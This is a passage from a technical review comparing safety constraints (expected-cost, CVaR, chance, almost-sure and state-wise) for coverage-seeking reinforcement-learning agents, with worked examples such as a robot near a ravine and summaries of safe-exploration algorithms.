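on the assumption that cost arrives evenly over the run. For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the discounted budget is 2.5. But if a run has 100 consecutive unsafe steps starting at step 500, its discounted cost from the start is only 0.42, even though the full cost is four times the budget. Yang acknowledges that the assumption isn't strictly correct, but expects it to be roughly adequate because training also uses predictions from later states. At the start of the unsafe stretch, the discounted cost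 is 63.

Averaging those predictions over states can also understate the CVaR of whole runs. Suppose the agent's first action determines whether a run costs 0 or 100, all the cost arrives at the end, and the agent picks the costly action 10% of the time. The critic's prediction is conditional on the action, so without discounting it predicts a CVaR of 0 after one action and 100 after the other. Averaged over the agent's choices, these predictions give 10, which is the mean cost, while the CVaR of whole runs is 100.

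Yang's definition of safety requires the CVaR to be within budget after every action the agent may take, which would rule out the costly action. But the rule that adjusts the weight on cost uses an average over sampled states and actions, so this policy would count as safe under a budget of 25. This difference matters for a coverage-seeking agent because its risk may come largely from its own random choice between plans.

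Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic (SL-SAC), the algorithm of Keswani and colleagues, avoids part of this problem. It keeps a quantile critic for improving the policy, but adjusts the weight on cost using the CVaR of recent complete runs. In the example, that would be about 100, and the weight would rise. Keswani and colleagues chose this design because a critic that underestimates the tail early in training would otherwise keep the penalty too low. The policy still learns which actions to avoid from discounted predictions, so a critic's errors can still misdirect it. ("Langevin" refers to noise that the algorithm adds when training its reward critics, to keep their predictions diverse.)

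Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten simulated tasks with a budget of 25, using five random seeds and 30 test runs. On seven tasks, it had the lowest mean cost of the main methods compared. For example, a simulated ant had a mean cost of 3.57 with SL-SAC and 10.60 with WCSAC. In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1, no method met the limit, which they attribute to unavoidable randomness in traffic.

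The ten-task comparison reports only mean costs, and the main experiments used α = 50%, so their "tail" is the worse half of all runs. The means still limit how high the tail average can be, because CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. In seven tasks, SL-SAC's mean cost was below 12.5, so the worst half of runs averaged less than the budget of 25. The same bound confirms that the worst tenth met the budget in only three tasks, where the mean was below 2.5. In the other tasks, the means don't show whether the worst tenth met it.

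### Caution that stops exploration

Penalizing the tail can also stop an agent from finding a safe way to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The budget is 5. If the guard appears on 15% of runs, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, which satisfies an expected-cost constraint, but its CVaR at 5% is 20. A CVaR-constrained agent should therefore take the long path.

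WCSAC learned to do so in only 60% of training attempts, and in 30% when the guard appeared on 10% of runs. McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), succeeded in 100% and 80%, respectively. In the maze, WCSAC could get stuck with a policy that took neither path. ORAC trains several cost critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While collecting data, it shifts actions toward those that might have a high reward and a low tail cost, judging uncertain actions optimistically.

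The advantage was smaller in two standard navigation tasks with a budget of 10. With α = 25%, the worst quarter of runs in the easier task averaged 10.0 for ORAC and 10.6 for WCSAC. In the harder task, both exceeded the budget, with ORAC at 12.7 and WCSAC at 11.4. ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training, since testing uncertain actions can incur costs that the final policy should avoid. A coverage-seeking agent already has an incentive to visit unfamiliar states, so it may need ORAC's optimism about uncertain actions less.

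### Few runs reach the tail

Estimating CVaR from complete runs avoids a critic's errors but uses little of the data. With α = 10%, the estimate uses only the worst ten runs in a batch of 100. Standard policy-gradient methods for CVaR also learn only from runs beyond the quantile, as *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

The problem is worst for the policies that the αd/x bound permits. Suppose one run in 400 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the true CVaR at 10% is 25. About 78% of 100-run batches contain no costly run and give an estimate of zero, while the others give 100 or more. An algorithm that adjusts its weight on cost after each batch would lower it after most batches and raise it sharply after a batch that contains a costly run.

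Critics can draw on more data, but their errors matter more in the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a critic's quantile predictions have a root-mean-square error of e, its CVaR estimate can be wrong by up to e/√α. That is 3.2e at α = 10% and 10e at 1%. A designer could subtract this margin from the budget, but Keswani and colleagues didn't in their experiments, partly because the true error is unknown.

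*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proposes sampling dangerous conditions more often. For example, a system that trains a driving agent could learn which hours are riskiest and train the agent more at those times. This helps when the danger comes from conditions the trainer can control, but it helps less when the agent's own random choice leads to a bad run, unless the trainer can control that choice too.

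A constraint can also apply CVaR to individual steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) does this with quantities such as a robot's speed, and its algorithm can learn from one run at a time. But the worst tenth of steps is different from the worst tenth of runs. If runs last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, then 1% of steps are unsafe under both the 90/10 policy and a policy with ten unsafe steps in every run. The two policies therefore have the same CVaR over steps, but their CVaRs over runs are 100 and 10.

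The empirical studies of constrained entropy maximization that Wolf and colleagues survey limit expected cost or the probability of failure, not CVaR. Yang suggests adding a CVaR constraint to the coverage algorithm CEM by adjusting its weight on cost according to the actual, undiscounted costs of the worst runs. Yang's CEM experiments used batches of 20 episodes. At α = 10%, each CVaR estimate from a batch of that size would depend on two runs. About 5% of batches would include the one-in-400 disaster.

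## Constraints that hold on every run and in every state

An almost-sure constraint requires P(C ≤ Δ) = 1, so there is no tail above Δ to estimate. A policy that exceeds Δ on even one run in a billion violates it. Low-cost runs can't offset a high-cost one, and no fraction of runs is exempt, but every run may reach Δ. A state-wise hard constraint is stricter because it forbids certain states and actions outright.

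### Why the agent has to remember the damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent can't meet such a budget well by looking only at its current state. The agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Right ends the run. With a budget of Δ = 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right.

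An agent without memory can't do this, because all five decisions look the same to it. If it goes left with any probability p above zero, it goes left six times in a row with probability p⁶, which is also above zero. So the only memoryless policy that meets the constraint goes right at once and earns nothing.

The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Let K be Δ minus the damage so far. The agent now chooses its action from the pair (s, K), and at K = 0 any further damage is a violation. Castellano and colleagues prove that an agent with this one extra number can earn as much as an agent that remembers its entire history. (Lu and Yi's recursion for failure probabilities tracks the same quantity.)

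### The smallest budget that makes an action safe

For each state s and action a, let k\*(s, a) be the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of staying within budget, provided it acts carefully afterwards. It satisfies

k\*(s, a) = max over possible s' of [ D(s, a, s') + min over a' of k\*(s', a') ],

where D is 1 if the move from s to s' can cause damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers whatever might happen next, and the minimum reflects the agent's freedom to pick the best action when it gets there.

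Suppose a robot starts in a shed, and the run ends when it reaches its dock. It can take a corridor, which causes no damage, or go through a yard. From the yard, it can reach the dock by crossing gravel, which always causes one unit of damage, or it can try driving over ice. On the ice, it reaches the dock undamaged with probability 99%, but with probability 1% it skids, takes one unit of damage and is still in the yard.

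The algorithm starts with zeros everywhere and applies the formula until nothing changes.

| Action | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shed: take the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shed: enter the yard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yard: cross the gravel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yard: drive over the ice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The ice needs a budget of 2 because a skid uses one unit and leaves the robot in the yard, where even the gravel needs one more. The algorithm has to start from zero to find the smallest solution, because adding the same constant to every k\* in the formula gives another solution.

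Castellano and colleagues show that a policy of this kind meets the constraint exactly when it never takes an action whose k\* exceeds the remaining budget. With Δ = 0, the robot must use the corridor. With Δ = 1, it may enter the yard but then has to cross the gravel. With Δ = 2, it may try the ice once, and after a skid it must take the gravel.

The tighter budget can increase the average damage. A coverage-seeking robot will try to visit the yard, and with Δ = 1 each visit causes one unit of damage. With Δ = 2 it can drive over the ice, which has a 1% chance of causing two units, so the expected damage is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The stricter constraint rules out that 1% chance but makes each visit fifty times as damaging on average.

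### Damage per run under the two kinds of limit

Castellano and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in the left/right example. The agent with an almost-sure budget of Δ = 5 took exactly five units of damage on every run. The other agent had a limit c on expected damage and no memory. Its best policy was to go left each time with probability c/(1 + c), which made its damage vary widely between runs. With c = 5, it goes left with probability 5/6, so one run in six has no damage, about a third have more than five units, and 2.6% have 20 or more.

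In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. With c = 5, both agents go left 8.3 times per run on average. But the agent with the almost-sure budget goes left at least five times on every run, while the other goes right immediately on 11% of runs and earns nothing on them.

The expected-cost limit also permits the predictable policy of going left exactly five times, since that policy has an expected damage of 5 too. But the limit doesn't require this policy, and an agent without memory can't follow it.

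### Up to Δ of harm on every run

An almost-sure budget doesn't limit how many runs include harm. In the earlier environment, with 90 safe states, 10 hazardous states and runs of 100 steps, the best coverage policy under Δ = 1 takes exactly one hazardous step on every run. Its state entropy is 4.534 nats, the same as under an expected-cost budget of 1 or a joint chance constraint with δ = 1%.

The three budgets allow equally good coverage here but distribute the harm differently. Under the chance constraint, the best agent spends one run in 100 entirely among hazards, and the other 99 are harmless. Under the almost-sure budget, every run includes a little harm. If the hazards only scratch the robot's paint, the almost-sure budget is probably better. If a single hazardous step wrecks the robot, that budget allows a wreck in every run, while the chance constraint allows one in 100.

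Whether a catastrophe can happen therefore depends on whether its cost exceeds Δ. With Δ = 25, a catastrophe with a cost of 26 never happens, but one with a cost of 20 can happen on every run. The designer doesn't need to set the cost precisely, as long as it is above Δ, whereas an expected-cost budget needs an enormous cost to make a catastrophe rare. Discounting would also remove this protection, because with a factor of 0.99, a cost of 26 falls below 25 by step 4.

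A coverage-seeking agent has reason to use any such permission. If two policies stay within Δ on every run, so does an agent that picks one of them at random at the start. The agent can therefore add a small fraction of runs that reach a new state, and the first visits raise its entropy as before. It needs no zero-cost runs to offset them. An exactly optimal policy visits every state that some permitted policy can reach. Even a catastrophe that traps the agent does not reduce its coverage if the agent enters it at the last step, as in the earlier example with one trap.

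### Training with the budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general training method in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"). The agent observes what fraction of its budget remains. After it exceeds the budget, a penalty n replaces the ordinary task cost at each further step. They prove that with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose total cost is finite also solves the almost-sure problem. In practice n must be finite, so the trained agent only approximates this solution. In a harder navigation test, a few runs exceeded the budget.

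Because the budget is just the starting value of a state variable, one trained policy can work with many different budgets. Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the environment, so any standard algorithm can use it almost unchanged. With a coverage algorithm, however, the designer has to leave the budget out of the entropy estimate. Otherwise, an algorithm that computes entropy over everything the agent observes will count different budget levels as different states. An agent with Δ = 3 could then stay in one room for four steps, take one unit of damage after each of the first three, and score 2 bits of entropy for visiting four budget levels.

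Finite penalties have a more basic weakness when the objective is state entropy. Like the finite costs in the earlier Boltzmann distribution, they can make visits to a state rare but never rule them out, even if the agent can reach the state only by overspending. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, charge each run that exceeds the budget λ times its total cost. They show that the probability of overspending is then at most

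(V_free − V_safe) / (λΔ),

where V_free is the best objective with no constraint at all and V_safe is the best that stays within budget on every run. The best agent under the penalty does at least as well as the safe one, which never pays it. Its expected penalty therefore can't exceed the difference, and each overspending run pays more than λΔ.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for rewards, but the same steps work for entropy. In the 90/10 example with Δ = 1, the difference is 4.605 − 4.534 = 0.071 nats, so λ = 100 limits overspending to at most about 0.07% of runs, which is still a chance constraint, though a strict one.

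### Budgets that must hold at every moment

If costs are never negative, a run that ends within budget was within budget throughout. But an agent that can earn budget back could overspend partway through a run and still end within budget. For example, if refuelling counts as a negative cost, a car's total fuel use could be within budget at the end of a trip even if it had run dry on the way. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the running total to stay within budget at every step of every run. Castellano and colleagues' constraint is the special case where each step costs 0 or 1.

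Their algorithm works forward from the starting state and a total cost of zero. From each pair of state and total, it follows every action that is certain to keep the total within budget. This produces a list of all the pairs the agent might encounter. The algorithm then uses ordinary planning to find the best policy over these pairs, or returns "Infeasible" if no policy exists.

The list can be very long when costs have many possible values. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general because, like Lu and Yi's planning problem, it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu avoid this difficulty by rounding costs, which keeps the list manageable but allows a run to exceed the budget by a small, chosen amount.

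They also prove that the best achievable reward can drop abruptly when a cost or budget changes slightly. Coverage can drop in the same way. If the cost of a hazardous step in the 90/10 example rises from 1 to 1.01 while Δ stays at 1, the constraint forbids every hazard and the entropy drops from 4.534 to 4.500 nats.

One of their results, that some deterministic policy is always optimal, holds for an ordinary reward because the agent can replace any random choice with the best of the actions it might have picked. The result can fail for coverage. For example, if each run visits four of a building's eight rooms and the building is predictable, a deterministic agent visits the same four every time and gets at most 2 bits of entropy. If two routes cover different halves of the building, choosing between them at random gives 3 bits.

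### Removing the states that lead to harm

A state-wise hard constraint is an almost-sure constraint with a budget of zero and a cost of 1 for each forbidden state or action. Wachi and colleagues also describe a version whose threshold varies over time, which suits a speed limit that changes during a drive.

A hard constraint has to exclude the unsafe states and every state from which the agent can't avoid reaching one. In a modified four-room example, room D contains an open shaft, and room C is a steep ramp from which the agent always slides into D. If the designer bans D, C must be banned too. In B, the agent can still stay, but it can't move on, because that leads to C. Only A and B remain, and an agent that divides its time evenly between them has a state entropy of 1 bit. Banning only D would seem to leave three rooms and an entropy of 1.58 bits.

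The general procedure is to remove every action that might lead to a removed state, then every state with no actions left, and to repeat until nothing changes. The surviving actions are those with k\* = 0. The agent can then maximize entropy over the remaining states and actions as if there were no constraint, which in a small, known environment is again a convex problem.

A constraint that covers only the steps within a run can permit an action that leads to danger afterwards. In a four-step run, an agent could enter C at the last step, and the run would end before it reached the shaft. A coverage-seeking agent gains a third room by doing this, but outside a simulator the robot would keep sliding. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring that the agent can stay safe forever. (This is a different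 Yang from the author of CEM.) The paper defines a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs in which all states are permitted and every possible next state also belongs to the zone.

An agent that avoids harm forever can still do something irreversible. The procedure doesn't exclude the harmless storeroom with the locking door, and the agent will enter it because it is one more state to cover.

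### Masks on actions

Once the safe actions are known, an action mask can block all others before the agent takes them. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule g(s, a) that equals 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. A learner proposes an action, and a separate module called the Guardian replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The learner also considers only permitted actions when it estimates future rewards, so its estimates don't include rewards it can never collect.

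Replacing a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one can distort coverage. Suppose a robot picks one of five steering positions with equal probability, and the two on the right would take it over an edge. If the program substitutes the nearest permitted position, the robot chooses the one closest to the edge 60% of the time and each of the other two 20%. If the program instead rescales the probabilities of the permitted positions, each gets a third. Cai and colleagues rescale when estimating value but substitute when acting, so the estimates don't quite match the robot's behavior.

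In Atari games, the guarded agent visited more states, and visited them more evenly, than agents with three other safety methods, and it nearly matched an agent without a guard. But the guarded agent was maximizing reward plus policy entropy, so the result doesn't show how a mask affects an agent that maximizes state entropy. Still, it is encouraging that blocking forbidden actions didn't confine the agent to a small area.

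In a later test of trained agents near unfamiliar safety boundaries, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. A mask that blocks every forbidden action should prevent all violations of its rule, so presumably the test involved boundaries that the rule did not cover, or the learner acted without the Guardian.

Cai and colleagues take the rule as given rather than learning it. This is reasonable for a game, but it leaves the designer to specify the rule, which is the hardest part. If the rule blocks only actions that cause immediate harm, the agent may still walk onto the ramp in room C, because the slide comes one step later.

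### Small risks count as much as large ones

The k\* formula ignores the probabilities of transitions and uses only whether they are possible. Suppose the gravel in the robot's yard is gone, leaving only ice. A skid leaves the robot back on the ice, so k\* = 1 + k\*, which no finite number satisfies, and the algorithm's estimate rises by one every round. The robot would exceed a budget of 5 only if it skidded six times in a row, which has a probability of one in a trillion. The constraint still forbids entering the yard, and no policy meets it if the robot starts there.

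Hard constraints on states have the same problem, and removing one state can force the removal of others. In the four rooms with the ramp, suppose that staying in B carries a one-in-a-million chance of drifting into C. Then B has no safe action, and the procedure removes it too. The agent has to stay in A, with a state entropy of zero. If staying in A carries a similar risk, no states remain. This outcome is routine when physical noise is modeled, as it commonly is, with a normal distribution, which gives some positive probability to a jump of any size.

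Moldovan and Abbeel rejected almost-sure guarantees because, they argue, in most environments there is always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the system. Sootla and colleagues also concede that the criterion can be too restrictive, but regard whether to use it as the designer's choice.

A designer can ignore very improbable transitions, but then the guarantee is no longer almost sure. If the ignored transitions have a combined probability of one in a million at each step, then by the union bound, a run of 1,000 steps has at most a 0.1% chance of including any of them. A policy that is perfectly safe in the simplified model therefore satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.1% in the real environment, with no limit on the damage in runs that fail. I think most "hard" guarantees should be described as chance constraints of this kind unless the environment is known exactly.

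The guarantee also depends on the list of hazards. A coverage-seeking agent treats any hazard the designer forgot to list as an ordinary state. If the list for the 90/10 environment leaves out one of the ten hazards, the agent covers 91 states evenly and spends about 1.1% of its time in the unlisted hazard. If it picks one of the 91 states at random at each step, it enters that hazard on about two-thirds of its 100-step runs, whereas an agent with a specific task might never go near it.

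### Learning which transitions are possible

Without a model, the agent has to learn where damage occurs, but it can't safely find a hazard by visiting it. Castellano and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simulator that can sample outcomes for any action in any state. Since k\* depends only on which transitions are possible, the learner needs to see each possible transition just once.

If a transition has probability at least μ, the chance of missing it in N samples is at most e^(−μN). There are at most 2|S|²|A| transitions to check, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and the 2 separates outcomes with and without damage. To find all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to draw

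N ≥ (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples for each state-action pair. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 1%, the logarithm is about 15.9. If no possible transition is rarer than 1%, the learner needs 1,590 samples per pair, or 636,000 in total. If the rarest has a probability of one in a million, the total is over six billion.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the run or on a required accuracy, which makes it modest by the standards of reinforcement learning. But μ is an assumption, and the learner treats any transition it hasn't seen as impossible, so a transition rarer than μ can go unnoticed and invalidate the guarantee. The learner also needs the simulator, because the samples have to include the damaging actions. Sampling on real hardware would wreck the robot 1,590 times for each action that always wrecks it.

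### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent explores without such a simulator, using a probability distribution over possible models of its environment. A policy is safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return home with at least a chosen probability, averaged over the models and the recall time.

The agent must have one return plan that works across the plausible models. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the way back from some place is the upper path in one and the lower path in the other. If the wrong path is fatal, going there is unsafe, even though each model contains a safe return. Planning with the average of the models can also make an unsafe policy look safe.

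They also use an example to argue against defining safety by a list of states. A safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same first action, but act differently afterwards. Once some risk is acceptable, the total risk depends on how often the agent takes it, which a fixed mask doesn't record.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. It first finds the best way home from every state, penalizing uncertainty about the model, and then plans exploration so that the average chance of return stays high enough. The experiments included exploring Martian terrain.

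This constraint addresses the locked storeroom directly, but it is still probabilistic. The random recall time also works like a discount factor. If each step has a 1% chance of recall, the recall comes before step 460 about 99% of the time. A policy that enters a trap at step 460 of every run can therefore meet a 99% requirement.

### Expanding a known safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, but not which other states are safe. Each state has a safety value, which must stay above a threshold and can't change too abruptly between neighboring states.

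This smoothness lets the agent judge a state before visiting it. Suppose a rover measures a safety margin of at least 6 where it stands, and the margin can fall by at most 2 per meter. Every spot within 3 meters must then have a margin of at least zero. SafeMDP adds a state to the set only if the state passes this test, the agent can reach it from the current set, and the agent can get back through safe states. The agent then takes a safe path to the state with the most uncertain measurement among those that might help expand the set.

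Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen precision, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck. A safe region surrounded by unsafe ground remains unexplored. A coverage-seeking agent could maximize entropy within the set of states currently classified as safe, but it would also need to take the measurements that expand that set. The method assumes that safety varies smoothly between states, so a sudden crevasse between two safe measurements would violate its assumptions.

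Yang, Zheng and Li deal with the opposite case, in which the designer knows the unsafe states but not exactly where actions lead. They point out that safe exploration is almost impossible with no model at all, because the agent can learn about dangerous transitions only by trying them. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), starts with a rough model that lists possible next states for each action, and the list must include the true next state.

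SEE alternates between two steps. It first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, counting an action as safe only if every outcome the model lists for it is safe. The agent then tries every action in the zone and learns where each one leads. Because similar actions in similar states have similar outcomes, these observations also rule out some of the listed outcomes for actions outside the zone. More actions then become provably safe, so the zone grows, and the process repeats until neither the zone nor the model changes. The second step suits a coverage-seeking agent because it requires reaching every part of the zone.

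Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three small simulated control tasks, and it violated no constraints during exploration. The table compares the final zones with the largest ones possible under the true dynamics.

| Task | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double integrator (a point that accelerates along a line) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

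The results depended heavily on what the designer knew beforehand. In the first task, the agent began with exact knowledge of a small region around the resting point. Without that knowledge, the final zone was 0.04% of the maximum. The designer also has to estimate the limit on how quickly outcomes can change between neighboring states and actions, which was actually 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the agent still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it stopped at about 1%. Too high an estimate makes the agent explore too little, but underestimating the limit can exclude the true outcome and make a dangerous action look safe.

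## The constraints compared on one example

Suppose a robot explores a plateau at no cost but can drop into a ravine it can't climb out of. Entering the ravine incurs a single cost of 100 per run, and someone carries the robot back to the plateau before the next run. Let p be the probability that the robot enters the ravine during a run. The expected-cost and CVaR constraints both have a budget of d = 1, and CVaR uses α = 10%. The chance constraint lets C exceed 1 on at most δ = 5% of runs, and the almost-sure constraint has a budget of Δ = 1. The state-wise constraint bans the ravine.

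The mean cost is 100p, so the expected-cost budget allows p up to 1%. For small p, the CVaR is 100p/0.1 = 1,000p, so the CVaR constraint allows up to 0.1%. Every entry exceeds the threshold of 1, so the chance constraint allows up to 5%.

| Constraint | Permitted p per run | Mean entries in 1,000 runs | Probability of at least one entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-cost | 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
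| CVaR | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| Chance | 5% | 50 | nearly 100% |
| Almost-sure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State-wise hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns assume that the runs are independent and that the robot enters as often as each constraint allows, as a coverage-seeking agent does at its optimum. The chance constraint is the loosest here, allowing fifty times as many entries as the CVaR constraint.

### The price of a catastrophe

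Suppose the designer assigns the ravine a cost of 1 instead of 100 and keeps the same budgets. If the robot enters on every run, its mean cost and CVaR are both 1, which is within budget. C never exceeds 1, so the policy also satisfies the chance and almost-sure constraints. Only the state-wise constraint still prevents the robot from entering.

| Price of entry | Expected-cost | CVaR | Chance | Almost-sure | State-wise |
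| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The cost scale therefore matters as much as the kind of constraint. Cutting the assigned cost from 100 to 10 loosens the expected-cost limit tenfold, as much as switching from CVaR to expected cost does. It also changes the ranking, because the expected-cost limit is stricter than the chance limit only if the assigned cost is above 20.

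Changing the unit of cost is harmless if the budget changes with it. Wachi and colleagues assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, which loses nothing in theory. But if the ravine's cost of 100 becomes 1, a budget of 1 has to become 0.01, and leaving it at 1 removes the protection. Giving all violations the same cost also hides differences between them. In the air-mission study of Bagci and colleagues, losing a crewed aircraft and landing with too little fuel both cost 1, so a policy could use its whole 5% allowance on lost aircraft. Units can also affect training. One of the study's algorithms adjusts its penalty by an amount that depends on the unit of cost, so Bagci and colleagues had to enter violation rates in percent.

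Kushwaha and colleagues mention that one can encode a hard constraint by sending every violation to an absorbing failure state with a heavy penalty. The table shows that a finite penalty still permits some failures under an expected-cost budget. An infinite penalty would permit none, but every policy with some chance of failure would then have infinite expected cost and infinite CVaR. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) warns that CVaR limits may become vacuous in this case.

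### Which constraints imply which

The next table uses the same budgets but allows any nonnegative run costs.

| A policy that meets | Also meets | Can still break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-wise, with only cost-free steps permitted | All the others | None of them |
| Almost-sure | Expected-cost, CVaR, chance | State-wise: one forbidden step of cost 1 on every run |
| CVaR | Expected-cost | Chance: a cost of 1.25 on 8% of runs |
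| Expected-cost | None of the others | CVaR: a cost of 100 on 1% of runs. Chance: a cost of 1.01 on 99% of runs |
| Chance | None of the others | Expected-cost: a cost of 100 on 5% of runs, with a mean of 5 |

The first row depends on the permitted steps having zero cost. If the designer permits any step that costs up to 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps can cost 10, which exceeds the almost-sure budget.

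A CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint if both use the same cost limit and the same percentage of runs. If the worst 5% of runs cost at most 1 on average, then at most 5% of runs can cost more than 1, a standard result that *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) takes from Nemirovski and Shapiro. Engineers use CVaR this way because it is the tightest convex approximation that guarantees the chance constraint. But it can be very strict. In the ravine example, it permits entry on only 0.05% of runs, while the chance constraint permits 5%. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) also reports that such approximations are often too conservative in practice. The convexity result also assumes that cost is a convex function of the decision, which generally isn't true when the decision is a policy.

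A chance constraint limits the mean only if something else caps the cost of a run. With a cap of 100, the mean can be at most 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95.

Wachi and colleagues try to reduce their seven formulations to two that constrain each step separately, one limiting its expected cost and the other limiting its actual cost with probability one. They first observe, correctly, that when costs are never negative, a run stays within its total budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. The sum in their statement stops one step early, but the proof uses the full sum. They then use the remaining budget as the threshold for each step, although their definition requires thresholds fixed in advance.

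Suppose a robot has two steps and a total budget of 1, so it may incur a cost of 1 at either the first step or the second. Fixed thresholds that permit both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also permit a total cost of 2. For the almost-sure constraint, adding the remaining budget to the state fixes this, which is the method Sootla and colleagues use. For the expected-cost constraint, the thresholds depend on the policy, so no single set reproduces the original limit.

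Mestres and colleagues' third result, which links the joint chance constraint to expected counts of unsafe steps, holds by the union bound. If a run has 1,000 steps and each has at most a 0.005% chance of being unsafe, the chance that the run includes an unsafe step is at most 5%, so fixed thresholds work here. They correct the discounted version by dividing the allowance by the factor κ in their bound, which would make it about 30 times smaller for their humanoid.

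The policies a constraint allows also depend on when it applies. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues that a policy can meet a limit from the initial state and still leave later parts of the run without an acceptable way forward, so it constrains those parts too. Suppose a slippery ramp always leads into the ravine. The expected remaining cost from the ramp is 100, so a limit of 1 at every reachable state rules out the ramp. The same limit applied only at the start allows the robot onto the ramp on up to 1% of runs.

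### What the constraints cost in coverage

To compare coverage, suppose the environment has 100 states and a run that enters the ravine spends all its time there. When the ravine holds 10 of those states, this is the earlier 90/10 example. The exponential of the state entropy (in nats) is the effective number of states, which is how many states would give the same entropy if the robot visited them evenly.

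| Constraint | Ravine of 10 states | Ravine of 50 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Chance | 98.3 | 61.0 |
| Expected-cost | 93.1 | 52.9 |
| CVaR | 90.5 | 50.4 |
| Almost-sure or state-wise | 90 | 50 |

Even a complete ban reduces coverage by only a tenth when the ravine is small, but every constraint reduces it a lot when the ravine is large. Relaxing the ban to the expected-cost limit then recovers only about three effective states, because rare visits are a poor way to cover a large region.

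A safety constraint usually reduces coverage only slightly when the robot can go around a hazard. In the grid world of Wolf and colleagues, the constrained agent's entropy was only slightly below the unconstrained maximum. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reviews related methods that plan paths so that a robot's time in each area matches a target distribution. It states that safety generally interferes with coverage, but that many paths cover an area equally well, especially over long horizons, so a planner can often pick a safe one. The robot can't safely cover an area if every way in is unsafe or there is no way out. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), for example, guarantees exploration only of places the system can safely reach and return from, less a margin for measurement error.

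### When no policy is acceptable

The permitted probabilities in the first table also show how much unavoidable risk each constraint allows. Suppose gusts blow the robot into the ravine on 0.5% of runs whatever it does. Some policies still meet the expected-cost and chance constraints, but none meets the CVaR, almost-sure or state-wise constraint. Small errors matter near a limit, and Lu and Yi note that a slightly wrong model can change which policies a chance constraint permits.

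*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case limit, suggests checking feasibility by setting the budget at a high quantile of the costs in an existing policy's successful outputs. This shows that some outputs stay within budget, which may be enough for a language model because it could reproduce one of them. But a robot can't choose the gusts, so one safe run doesn't prove that any policy is safe on every run.

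Moldovan and Abbeel used a simulated rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars to test the effect of accepting some risk. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. They measured how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the entropy of the rover's terrain estimate.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
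| --- | --- |
| 100% | Exploration impossible |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

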